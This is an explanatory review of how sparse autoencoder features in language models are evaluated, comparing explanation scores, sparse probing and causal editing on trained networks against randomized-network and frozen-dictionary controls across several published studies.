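# Metrics that separate what a network has learned from features a dictionary would find anyway

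## Sparse autoencoders, explanation scores and random controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network fit to the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can describe. One SAE can yield tens of thousands of parts, and the largest have yielded millions. That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have a language model describe each part, and they grade the description by how well it predicts when the part is active. The grades are often high, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that they can be about as high when the larger network has random weights and has learned nothing. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a good grade whether a part reflects the network's training, and they have proposed other measures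 that might show this.

### The autoencoder

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, often a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the running total at each token's position is the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training lowers the next-token cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually followed. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, and 10.8 if it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

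Single units inside such a network are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this may happen because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It does so by giving each feature its own direction, which works as long as few features are active at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

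It has two halves. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation vector with $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into a much longer code $\mathbf{z}$ with $m$ entries, nearly all of them zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry $z_j$ is the activation of one latent, and a latent fires when its entry is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent:

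$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

The full set of directions $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, fitted dictionaries of 73,728 directions to Gemma-2-2B, an open model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The classic training loss penalizes bad reconstruction and dense codes together:

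$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1\right]$$

In this version $f$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and the researcher tunes $\lambda$ until the code is sparse enough. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, argued for the TopK variant instead. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest, so it doesn't need the penalty, which also shrinks every activation toward zero. Two other common variants are BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold.

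Two numbers summarize how an SAE is doing. L0 is the count of non-zero entries in $\mathbf{z}$, usually averaged over tokens; TopK fixes it at $k$. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\rVert_2^2\right]}$$

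Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average activation. It doesn't measure whether any latent is meaningful.

### Explanations and their scores

To find out what a latent stands for, researchers run a large body of text through the network and the SAE, collect passages on which the latent fires, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. A scorer, also a language model, then uses this explanation to predict where the latent fires in new text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for single neurons, and others applied it to SAEs. The details vary widely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) showed the explaining model 40 passages of 32 tokens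 each, while Korznikov and colleagues used up to 15 of the passages on which the latent fired most strongly.

Three ways of scoring dominate:

- *Simulation.* The scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, with 0 as chance.
- *Detection.* The scorer sees whole passages and judges which of them contain a token that makes the latent fire.
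- *Fuzzing.* The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fall on tokens where the latent fires.

Detection and fuzzing are yes-or-no tasks, and some researchers report accuracy. Others report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

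A neuron that Bills and colleagues found makes a good worked case, here carried over to a latent with invented numbers. It fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation is simply "the word *stop*". Suppose the scorer gives six passages these probabilities:

| Passage | Latent fires? | Scorer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| we don't stop for lunch | yes | 0.95 |
| I can't stop laughing | yes | 0.90 |
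| please don't stop now | yes | 0.80 |
| wait at the bus stop | no | 0.85 |
| frozen vegetables on sale | no | 0.10 |
| a letter from the bank | no | 0.05 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The scorer misranks only the pair of the bus stop passage and "please don't stop now", so the detection AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Replacing the bus stop passage with a random one that doesn't contain "stop" raises AUROC to 1, although the explanation is just as wrong. In simulation, the predicted and true activations correlate perfectly on "please don't stop now" alone (counting each word as one token), but adding the bus stop passage lowers the correlation to 0.66. Fuzzing can miss the error because a scorer given only the explanation "the word *stop*" will still classify a mark on "now" as misplaced.

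Random negatives rarely contain the near misses that would expose an over-broad explanation, and Gao and colleagues expect this problem to worsen as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. The scores track human judgment to some degree. Paulo and colleagues had people rate explanations of 81 latents, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But both the ratings and the scores measure only how well an explanation fits the text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the original work, cautions that explanations describe a correlation and leave out downstream effects. A neuron that fires on periods might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

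### Where an explainable latent can come from

A latent with a clear explanation and a high score could be explainable because of the text, the network's architecture, how the dictionary was fitted, or what the network learned in training.

The text has plenty of structure before any network touches it. Most words and most topics are absent from most sentences, so language is sparse already, and Heap and colleagues give a short argument for why this sparsity survives an untrained layer. Let the input be a sparse combination of directions plus noise, $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{s} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, with $\mathbf{s}$ mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

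$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{W}\boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

which is again a sparse combination plus noise, with the same $\mathbf{s}$ and new directions. Nothing in the argument requires $\mathbf{W}$ to be a learned matrix. Bricken and colleagues saw something like this when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and fitted an SAE to the result. They got many latents for single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature", and could make little sense of the others.

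Architecture matters too, because a transformer's residual stream carries each token's own vector forward through every layer, whether or not the network is trained. Untrained layers may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a two-layer network with random weights, and in both cases SAEs could describe the output more sparsely than the input at the same explained variance. These were toy experiments, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in a full-sized random transformer.

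Fitting the dictionary can also produce features that look meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ reconstructs every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the space, without finding any structure. Real dictionaries are finite, but Korznikov and colleagues note that with tens of thousands of directions, some latents will line up with a recognizable topic by chance. If similar passages produce similar activations, a latent that covers one small region of the space will also tend to fire on passages with something in common.

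Learned structure is what training put into the network. An induced feature is one that the text, the architecture or the fitting of the dictionary would produce even in a network that had learned nothing. A single latent can reflect both. For example, a latent for "stop" after a negation depends on English having the phrase, and perhaps also on the network having learned to treat it as a unit. Bricken and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two. The SAE is fitted to activations at one point in the network and gets no information about what later layers do with them. They reasoned that if a latent's effects on the output also match its explanation, the match must be a property of the model. Measures based on ablation and steering rely on this argument.

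### Two kinds of random control

For a randomized network, researchers replace the network's weights with random ones, fit an SAE as usual and compute the same measure. This keeps the text, architecture and fitting procedure the same while removing what the network learned, though how much it removes depends on how the weights are randomized. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, once for the whole network and once for everything except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. The second version keeps some learned structure because the token vectors come from training. They also used the network at step 0, before any training. As a harsher control, they kept the trained weights but fed in fresh Gaussian noise for every token, so repeated tokens got different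 vectors. This removes the text's structure and should bring explanation scores down to chance.

The frozen-dictionary control uses a trained network but keeps part of the SAE random. Korznikov and colleagues built three versions. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the rest. The second fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so the firing patterns are random apart from a learned threshold. The third, called soft-frozen, lets the decoder directions move during training but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. Each direction can therefore rotate by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to adapt, so this version is only partly random.

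A measure that comes out the same on a trained and a randomized network does not respond to the network's training. One that comes out the same for a trained and a frozen dictionary does not respond to the dictionary's training, but it may still reflect what the network learned, because even a random encoder receives activations that contain all of the network's learned structure. A measure can therefore pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, the information that the codes carry about the next word could drop sharply on a randomized network but hardly change with a frozen decoder. Explanation scores have done badly on both comparisons. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores on a randomly initialized GPT-2, and Korznikov and colleagues got scores from soft-frozen dictionaries close to those of fully trained ones.

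Randomization tests of this kind have a precedent in computer vision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reran methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision on classifiers with random weights and on classifiers trained on shuffled labels. With random weights, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

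Both controls are stricter than a comparison with chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of effects that are large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. An AUROC of 0.8 is far above the chance level of 0.5, but it is not evidence of learning if a random network also reaches 0.8. The paper also lists other controls, such as resetting a single block of layers or using partly trained checkpoints, each suited to a different question.

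### What a useful measure must do

A measure can only compare a trained network with a randomized one if it is meaningful for both, and some common measures are not. Loss recovered, for example, is the share of a network's prediction ability that remains when SAE reconstructions replace its activations. A randomized network has almost no prediction ability to lose, so Heap and colleagues regard the measure as meaningful only for the trained network.

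The difference between trained and randomized networks must also exceed the noise in the scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the scoring procedure while keeping the network fixed. On the small open model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The mean simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across text collections, so a gap of 0.1 between a trained and a randomized network would mean little if the two had been scored on different text. Mean detection scores were steadier, between 0.66 and 0.69, but scores of single latents were not. The ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as often as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human raters in the study by Paulo and colleagues,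 was unreliable under every change that van der Ben and colleagues tried. A fair comparison therefore uses the same text, explaining model and scorer for both networks, and should be repeated with new draws and new SAE training runs.

Finally, the difference in scores between trained and randomized networks has to reflect what the trained network learned, which is the hardest condition to check. Training changes both the pattern and the overall size of a network's weights, and a measure can be affected by the size alone. Heap and colleagues found that on some measures their re-randomized networks, whose weights matched the trained ones in scale, came closer to the trained network than the step-0 network did. They suspect that scale is the cause. Test data can matter as much. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original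 tests, passes them on tasks designed to remove confounding factors. A measure might also separate trained from randomized networks perfectly just because only the trained one predicts text well. That would not show whether any given latent represents something the network learned.

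## Explanation scores on trained and randomized transformers

Researchers can compute an explanation score for any latent, even if the network it comes from has learned nothing, so they can compare trained and randomized networks directly. Heap and colleagues did this for five models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models that differ mainly in size.

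### Design and scores

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of text and kept 32 latents active per token. It had 64 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, so each SAE for Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, had 262,144 latents. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to write the explanations and score them by fuzzing.

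They ran the whole procedure on five versions of each network and plotted the results as ROC curves. The curves for the trained and randomized versions lie close together, and far from the curve for the control. Heap and colleagues also print individual scores for 16 latents per version of Pythia-6.9B, two drawn at random from each of eight layers. These are the averages:

| Version | Layer weights | Token vectors | Mean AUROC | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
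|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, token vectors kept | random, same scale as learned | learned | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomized throughout | random, same scale as learned | random, same scale as learned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | as before training | as before training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | learned | fresh noise at every token | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

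An average over 16 latents has a standard error of about 0.03, so the differences between the first four versions are within the noise. The control scores at chance. In the later layers the trained network scores lowest of the four, and Heap and colleagues also note its decline there in their full curves. Each cell has only eight latents, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that training raises the score in later layers, where one would expect the most learned structure.

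The control keeps all the trained layer weights but receives noise instead of token vectors, and it scores at chance. Networks with random weights score like the trained one as long as each token keeps the same vector, and it makes no visible difference whether those vectors are learned or random. So high scores depend on consistent token vectors and do not require training. The trained layers could still contribute to the trained network's score, since layers trained on real token vectors may not work properly on noise.

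Heap and colleagues checked whether their settings had produced the similar scores for trained and randomized models by varying the expansion factor from 16 to 128 on Pythia-160M, training SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models, and adding detection scoring for all five. The scores stayed close. On Pythia-1B they also tried a very small SAE, with an expansion factor of 2 and only 4 active latents per token. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse and preserved less of the model's predictions, yet its explanation scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs. The scores therefore did not reveal either a poor dictionary or an untrained network. They did fall sharply in the later layers when an SAE on the same model was severely undertrained, on only a million tokens.

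Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Larger models have larger SAEs, and Heap and colleagues suspect that the latents in larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to classify. The small SAE on Pythia-1B gives this idea little support, because it scored about the same as the default with 1/32 as many latents.

Reconstruction quality followed a similar pattern. Explained variance was often far lower for the control than for the other versions, and reconstruction error grew from layer to layer in the control but shrank in the others. Heap and colleagues point out that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance, so Gaussian vectors give an SAE the least structure to use. They also expect successive layers to make the noise less Gaussian and easier to reconstruct. The control's growing error fits poorly with that expectation,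 unless the error grew only because the activations did.

### What the latents fire on

Individual latents help explain the high scores. One latent from layer 12 of the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B fires on the token "trainers". Its top three passages are about tennis coaches, simulators for medical training and Asics running shoes, with nearly equal activations of 13.1, 13.1 and 13.0. A network that used context would likely distinguish these meanings. Another latent, from layer 16 of a re-randomized version, fires on "record", whether the passage is about a record of publications, a refinery running at a record rate or a project to record oral history. Its explanation names the token and gets an AUROC of 0.969, because knowing the token is almost enough to predict where such a latent fires.

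The trained network also has latents that respond to a single word, such as one for "black" in layer 4 that scores 0.993. Its latents for broader patterns can score worse. In layer 28 of a re-randomized version, a latent fires on the ampersand, and its explanation is correct, with an AUROC of 1.000. In layer 28 of the trained network, a latent fires inside the name Procter & Gamble, across passages about the company's history, brands and advertising. A person would probably spot the company at once, but Llama described the latent as short fragments of words, and the AUROC was 0.713. The trained network's latent may well carry more information, but it scores lower because Llama's explanation missed the pattern.

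Some explanations score highly even though they don't fit the example passages. In one re-randomized network, a latent fires on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". Its explanation is "polite expressions of gratitude", and its AUROC is 0.946. In the trained network, a latent fires on "Kre" in surnames such as Kreber. Its explanation is about words that start with "Re", and its AUROC is 0.961. Heap and colleagues print only five passages per latent, so both latents may also fire on text that fits their explanations better. If they don't, the scorer must have used some cue other than the explanation to identify the correctly marked passages.

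### Two possible causes

Random networks could score well because their layers preserve the sparse structure of the text, or because the layers add sparsity of their own.

The argument for preservation was that a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ changes the directions but not the sparse code $\mathbf{s}$. An SAE could still fail to find the code if $\mathbf{W}$ turned distinct directions into nearly identical ones. Large random matrices rarely do. Suppose $\mathbf{W}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. For two unit vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$,

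$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{u})\cdot(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v})\right] = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}, \qquad \text{Var}\left[(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{u})\cdot(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v})\right] = \frac{1 + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v})^2}{n}.$$

With $n = 4096$ and perpendicular vectors, the standard deviation is $1/64$, or about 0.016. Perpendicular directions stay almost perpendicular, so the new dictionary should be about as easy to recover as the old one.

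Token vectors are an extreme case of sparse input. Let the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ be the vectors of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The vector that enters the first layer is exactly one of these columns, so $\mathbf{s}$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This is true for both learned and random token vectors, and only the control lacks this structure. An SAE with 262,144 latents has room for one latent per token, so one would expect it to find latents for single tokens such as "trainers" or "record".

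Transformer layers also include nonlinear operations, so Heap and colleagues tested what nonlinear layers do. They drew 10,000 samples of three features from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large, and projected them onto two dimensions. Because one feature usually dominates a sample, the points form arms, one along each feature's direction. They then passed the points through a two-layer ReLU network with random weights. The arms remained, with fewer points between them. This suggested that random layers might sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

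A larger experiment used 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in a suitable range. Heap and colleagues measured recovery by finding the closest decoder direction to each true one and averaging the cosine similarities. The true directions of the random network's output are unknown, so there they measured how sparse a code could be at a given explained variance, and compared this with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.

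SAEs could represent the structured data with much sparser codes than the noise before either passed through the random network. Afterwards, the codes for the structured data were only slightly sparser. The random network's output was fairly sparse regardless of the input.

Heap and colleagues repeated the test with the token vectors of Pythia models and with GloVe vectors, which are based on which words occur near each other in a large body of text. The GloVe vectors differed less from matched noise than the artificial data had. Passing either type of word vector through a random network again allowed sparser codes. They ran the artificial-data test with ten random seeds and the word-vector test with one.

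These experiments don't show which cause matters more in a full transformer, since the two-layer networks have no attention or residual stream. A sparse code also isn't necessarily explainable. In the main experiment's control, Gaussian noise passed through up to 29 layers of Pythia-6.9B, and the latents still scored at chance. Those layers had trained weights, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that sparsity created by the layers does little to raise explanation scores unless the input has consistent structure. That favors preservation as the main source of the high scores, even if random layers also make activations sparser.

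### An earlier control with a more favorable conclusion

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded from their one-layer transformer with shuffled weights that training gives a network richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. Their explanation scores are closer to those of Heap and colleagues than this conclusion suggests. They fitted SAEs to the activations of the transformer's 512 neurons, had Anthropic's language model Claude explain each latent, and scored the explanations by simulation on 60 new passages, using rank correlation. The randomized network had the higher median score.

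The trained network's latents scored higher once Bricken and colleagues set aside single-token latents, those for which the same token had the largest activation in all 20 top passages. The randomized network had more of these single-token latents, and they were purer, firing on the same token even when they fired weakly. Its remaining latents scored about as badly as single neurons.

Invented numbers show how an average can hide this. Suppose single-token latents score 0.95 in both networks. They make up 70% of the latents in the randomized network and 30% in the trained one. The other latents score 0.55 in the randomized network and 0.78 in the trained one:

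$$\text{Randomized: } 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.55 = 0.83$$

$$\text{Trained: } 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.78 = 0.83$$

The averages match even though the trained network scores much higher on every latent that isn't tied to one token. Something similar probably happened in the Pythia experiments, where latents in randomized networks also tended to fire on fewer distinct tokens.

Bricken and colleagues made two further comparisons, and both favored the trained network partly because of how they were designed. In one, a person rated latents on a 14-point scale. Most of the trained network's latents scored high, while the randomized network's split into one cluster at zero and another at intermediate scores. But up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether a latent's effect on the output matched its interpretation, which never happens in the randomized network because its weights are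 shuffled.

The other comparison used only effects on the output. A latent's decoder direction raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers those of others. Claude received the explanation and a list of 100 tokens, half drawn from those the latent raised most and half chosen at random, and judged which would plausibly follow. The median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5, or chance, for the randomized network's latents. Shuffled output weights make a chance-level score almost inevitable, so the test separates the two networks reliably, but that separation is uninformative. A more useful measure is how far a given latent in the trained network scores above chance, because nothing in the SAE's training refers to the output.

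The two studies support a narrower conclusion than the Pythia paper's first title suggested. In January 2025 Heap and colleagues called it *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the revised version of January 2026, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, has a title about the metrics. The first abstract reported similarly interpretable latents across model sizes and layers. In the final one, Heap and colleagues write that the scores are similar "in many settings", and that high average scores do not by themselves guarantee that an SAE has found learned features. They suspect that the trained network has more abstract latents than the random one, which the usual scores fail to pick out. They recommend measuring abstractness directly and always including a randomized baseline.

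### Board games, where the answers are known

Even after single-token latents are separated out, explanation scores have another weakness, because the explaining model sees what a latent does before writing a description to suit it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* by fixing the list of features in advance. They used two small language models, one trained on transcripts of 20 million random games of Othello and the other on transcripts of 16 million human games of chess. The transcripts list the moves but never show the board, yet both models predict legal moves almost perfectly. Earlier work had also shown that linear classifiers can read the position of the pieces from the models' activations. A program can compute the true position at any point in a game, including, for example, whether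 there is a knight on f3, so researchers can check latents against it without any written explanation.

Their first measure, coverage, asks whether each property on the list has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Precision is the share of "on" moments at which the property holds, and recall is the share of moments with the property at which the latent is "on". The $F_1$ score combines the two:

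$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For each property $g$ in a list $\mathcal{G}$, coverage takes the best $F_1$ score that any latent $j$ achieves at any of ten thresholds, and then averages:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t,\,j} F_1(j, t; g)$$

For chess, the basic list has 768 entries, one for each of twelve kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

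Coverage has no fixed chance level. If a property holds in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always on has precision $p$ and recall 1, which gives $F_1 = 2p/(1+p)$, or 0.46 when $p = 0.3$. Taking the best of thousands of latents raises the chance level further, so a coverage score is hard to interpret without a randomized network to compare it with.

The other measure, board reconstruction, allows a latent to represent a pattern of several pieces. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95% precise for some piece on some square. Whenever one of these latents fired in 1,000 new games, they predicted every piece placement for which it was precise, then compared the predicted board with the real one.

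*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen's account of the study, describes one such latent in the chess model. When the latent fires, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3. When its activation exceeds half its maximum, there is also a 98% chance of a black bishop on g4.

The best SAEs reached reconstruction scores of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello. On both measures, SAEs fitted to the trained models did substantially better than SAEs fitted to the same architectures with random weights. Average explanation scores had largely failed to show this difference in Pythia.

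The contrast probably comes mainly from the kind of feature under test. The position of a knight depends on the sequence of moves so far, and a network has to combine many tokens to represent it. A latent that fires on one token can earn a perfect explanation score but carries little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues noticed many such latents in their trained models too. These latents would raise an average explanation score but would not affect coverage unless they matched a property on the list. The gap between trained and randomized board-game models might therefore have been much smaller if the researchers had scored written explanations instead.

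Even when the correct answers are known, shortcuts in the data can inflate a score. Early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a network can predict much of the board from how far into the transcript it is. Karvonen therefore left starting squares out. The first layer of the chess model has very little information about the board, but an SAE on that layer scored 0.52 with starting squares included and 0.01 without them. Common openings are another possible shortcut. A reader of Karvonen's account suggested that the latent for the knight and bishop might respond to an opening in which both pieces stand on those squares. The randomized models received the same openings and did much worse, so the openings alone cannot explain the overall result, though they might still explain that latent.

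The approach depends on having the right list. Even the best SAEs fell short of linear classifiers trained on the true positions, which scored 0.98 for chess. Reconstruction worked much better for some strategic properties than for others, scoring 0.92 for whether a player can capture en passant but 0.20 for whether there is a pinned piece. A low score could mean that the SAE missed the feature or that the model never represented it. For ordinary language, a comparable list barely exists. Karvonen cites Anthropic's check for latents that correspond to chemical elements, where string matching cannot reliably distinguish the metal lead from the verb.

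## Random dictionaries fitted to a trained network

Researchers have no list of true features for ordinary language, so they usually judge a language model's SAE by indirect measures such as reconstruction quality and explanation scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested several of these measures by comparing ordinary SAEs with frozen dictionaries on the same trained networks.

### The three baselines

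The baselines are SAEs with a frozen decoder, a frozen encoder, or a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random initial values. The unrestricted parameters train as usual. With a frozen encoder, for example, the SAE still learns how large each random projection must be for a latent to fire, and which direction the latent then adds to the reconstruction.

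Korznikov and colleagues drew the random values in two ways. Uniform directions come from the unit sphere and contain no information about the network. Covariance-matched directions come from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the trained network's real activations, so they favor the directions in which those activations vary most. For their main results, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever kind worked better, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and uniform for the other two.

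The experiments used SAEs fitted to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layers 12 and 19 of 26, and of Llama-3-8B at layer 16 of 32. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of web text and had 32 latents per residual-stream dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The trained SAEs and their baselines had the same starting values, data order and settings. L0 ranged from 80 to 320, and the detailed comparisons used three random seeds at an L0 of 160.

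### Sparse probing and causal editing

Sparse probing tests how well one or a few latents predict a labeled concept. Suppose the concept is positive sentiment in product reviews. For each latent, the researcher compares the mean activation on positive and negative reviews, then keeps the $k$ latents with the largest differences and trains a linear classifier on their activations alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy, with 0.5 as chance. Korznikov and colleagues averaged this score over tasks of five types: a person's profession, product category and sentiment, human language, programming language, and news topic.

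The causal editing test used RAVEL, a benchmark that measures whether swapping some latents can change one fact about a thing without changing others. For example, given the sentence "Paris is in France", the SAE encodes the activation at "Paris" and, separately, the one at "Tokyo". A mask trained for this task selects latents at "Paris" and replaces their values with those from "Tokyo". The decoder turns the altered code back into an activation, and the network continues from there. After a good edit, the network's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The cause metric is how often the targeted fact changes, the isolation metric is how often other facts stay the same, and the RAVEL score is the average of the two.

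An edit that does nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, while an edit that changes all of Paris's attributes to Tokyo's scores 1 on cause and 0 on isolation. Both average 0.5, so a dictionary that cannot separate a city's attributes should score about 0.5.

Explained variance and RAVEL also depend on both the encoder and the decoder of the SAE, while explanation scores and sparse probing use only the latents' activations. Freezing the decoder can lower the latter two scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns, so the frozen encoder is the more direct control for them.

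### Scores of trained and frozen dictionaries

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, with standard deviations across runs:

| Variant | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.90 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.88 |
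| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 ± 0.000 | 0.669 ± 0.010 | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.562 ± 0.027 | – |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 | – |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 ± 0.004 | 0.609 ± 0.010 | 0.682 ± 0.008 | 0.400 ± 0.039 | – |

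In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline does as well on all three. The explanation and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, which scores 0.659 on probing. The probing figure comes from the covariance-matched frozen decoder, which scores 0.554 on editing.

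An edit that does nothing has an editing score of 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoders about 0.06. The frozen decoder thus keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage, although Korznikov and colleagues describe it as performing surprisingly well. Only the soft-frozen decoder keeps all of the advantage, and at an L0 of 320 it reaches 0.78, above the trained SAE. At the other two sites, every BatchTopK and JumpReLU score, trained or frozen, lies between 0.48 and 0.53. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats layer 12 as the only informative site for this test.

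For the explanation scores, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents per variant and had GPT-4o-mini write the explanations. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each of 100 passages made the latent fire, which half of them did. The score is its accuracy, so chance is 0.5. The soft-frozen decoder scores nearly as well as the trained SAE, but the frozen encoder does much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The frozen encoder is the control that bears most directly on explanation scores, and compared with it, training the dictionary makes a large difference.

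Some of the frozen encoder's latents are still easy to explain, such as one that fires on the names of sports teams. Korznikov and colleagues suggest chance alignment as the reason. This could well explain the probing scores, because sparse probing picks the best of 73,728 latents. It accounts less well for the average explanation scores, because the 200 latents were a random sample and a few chance alignments could not raise the average much. A random projection is also more likely to single out team names if their activations already lie close together, which may be a result of the network's training.

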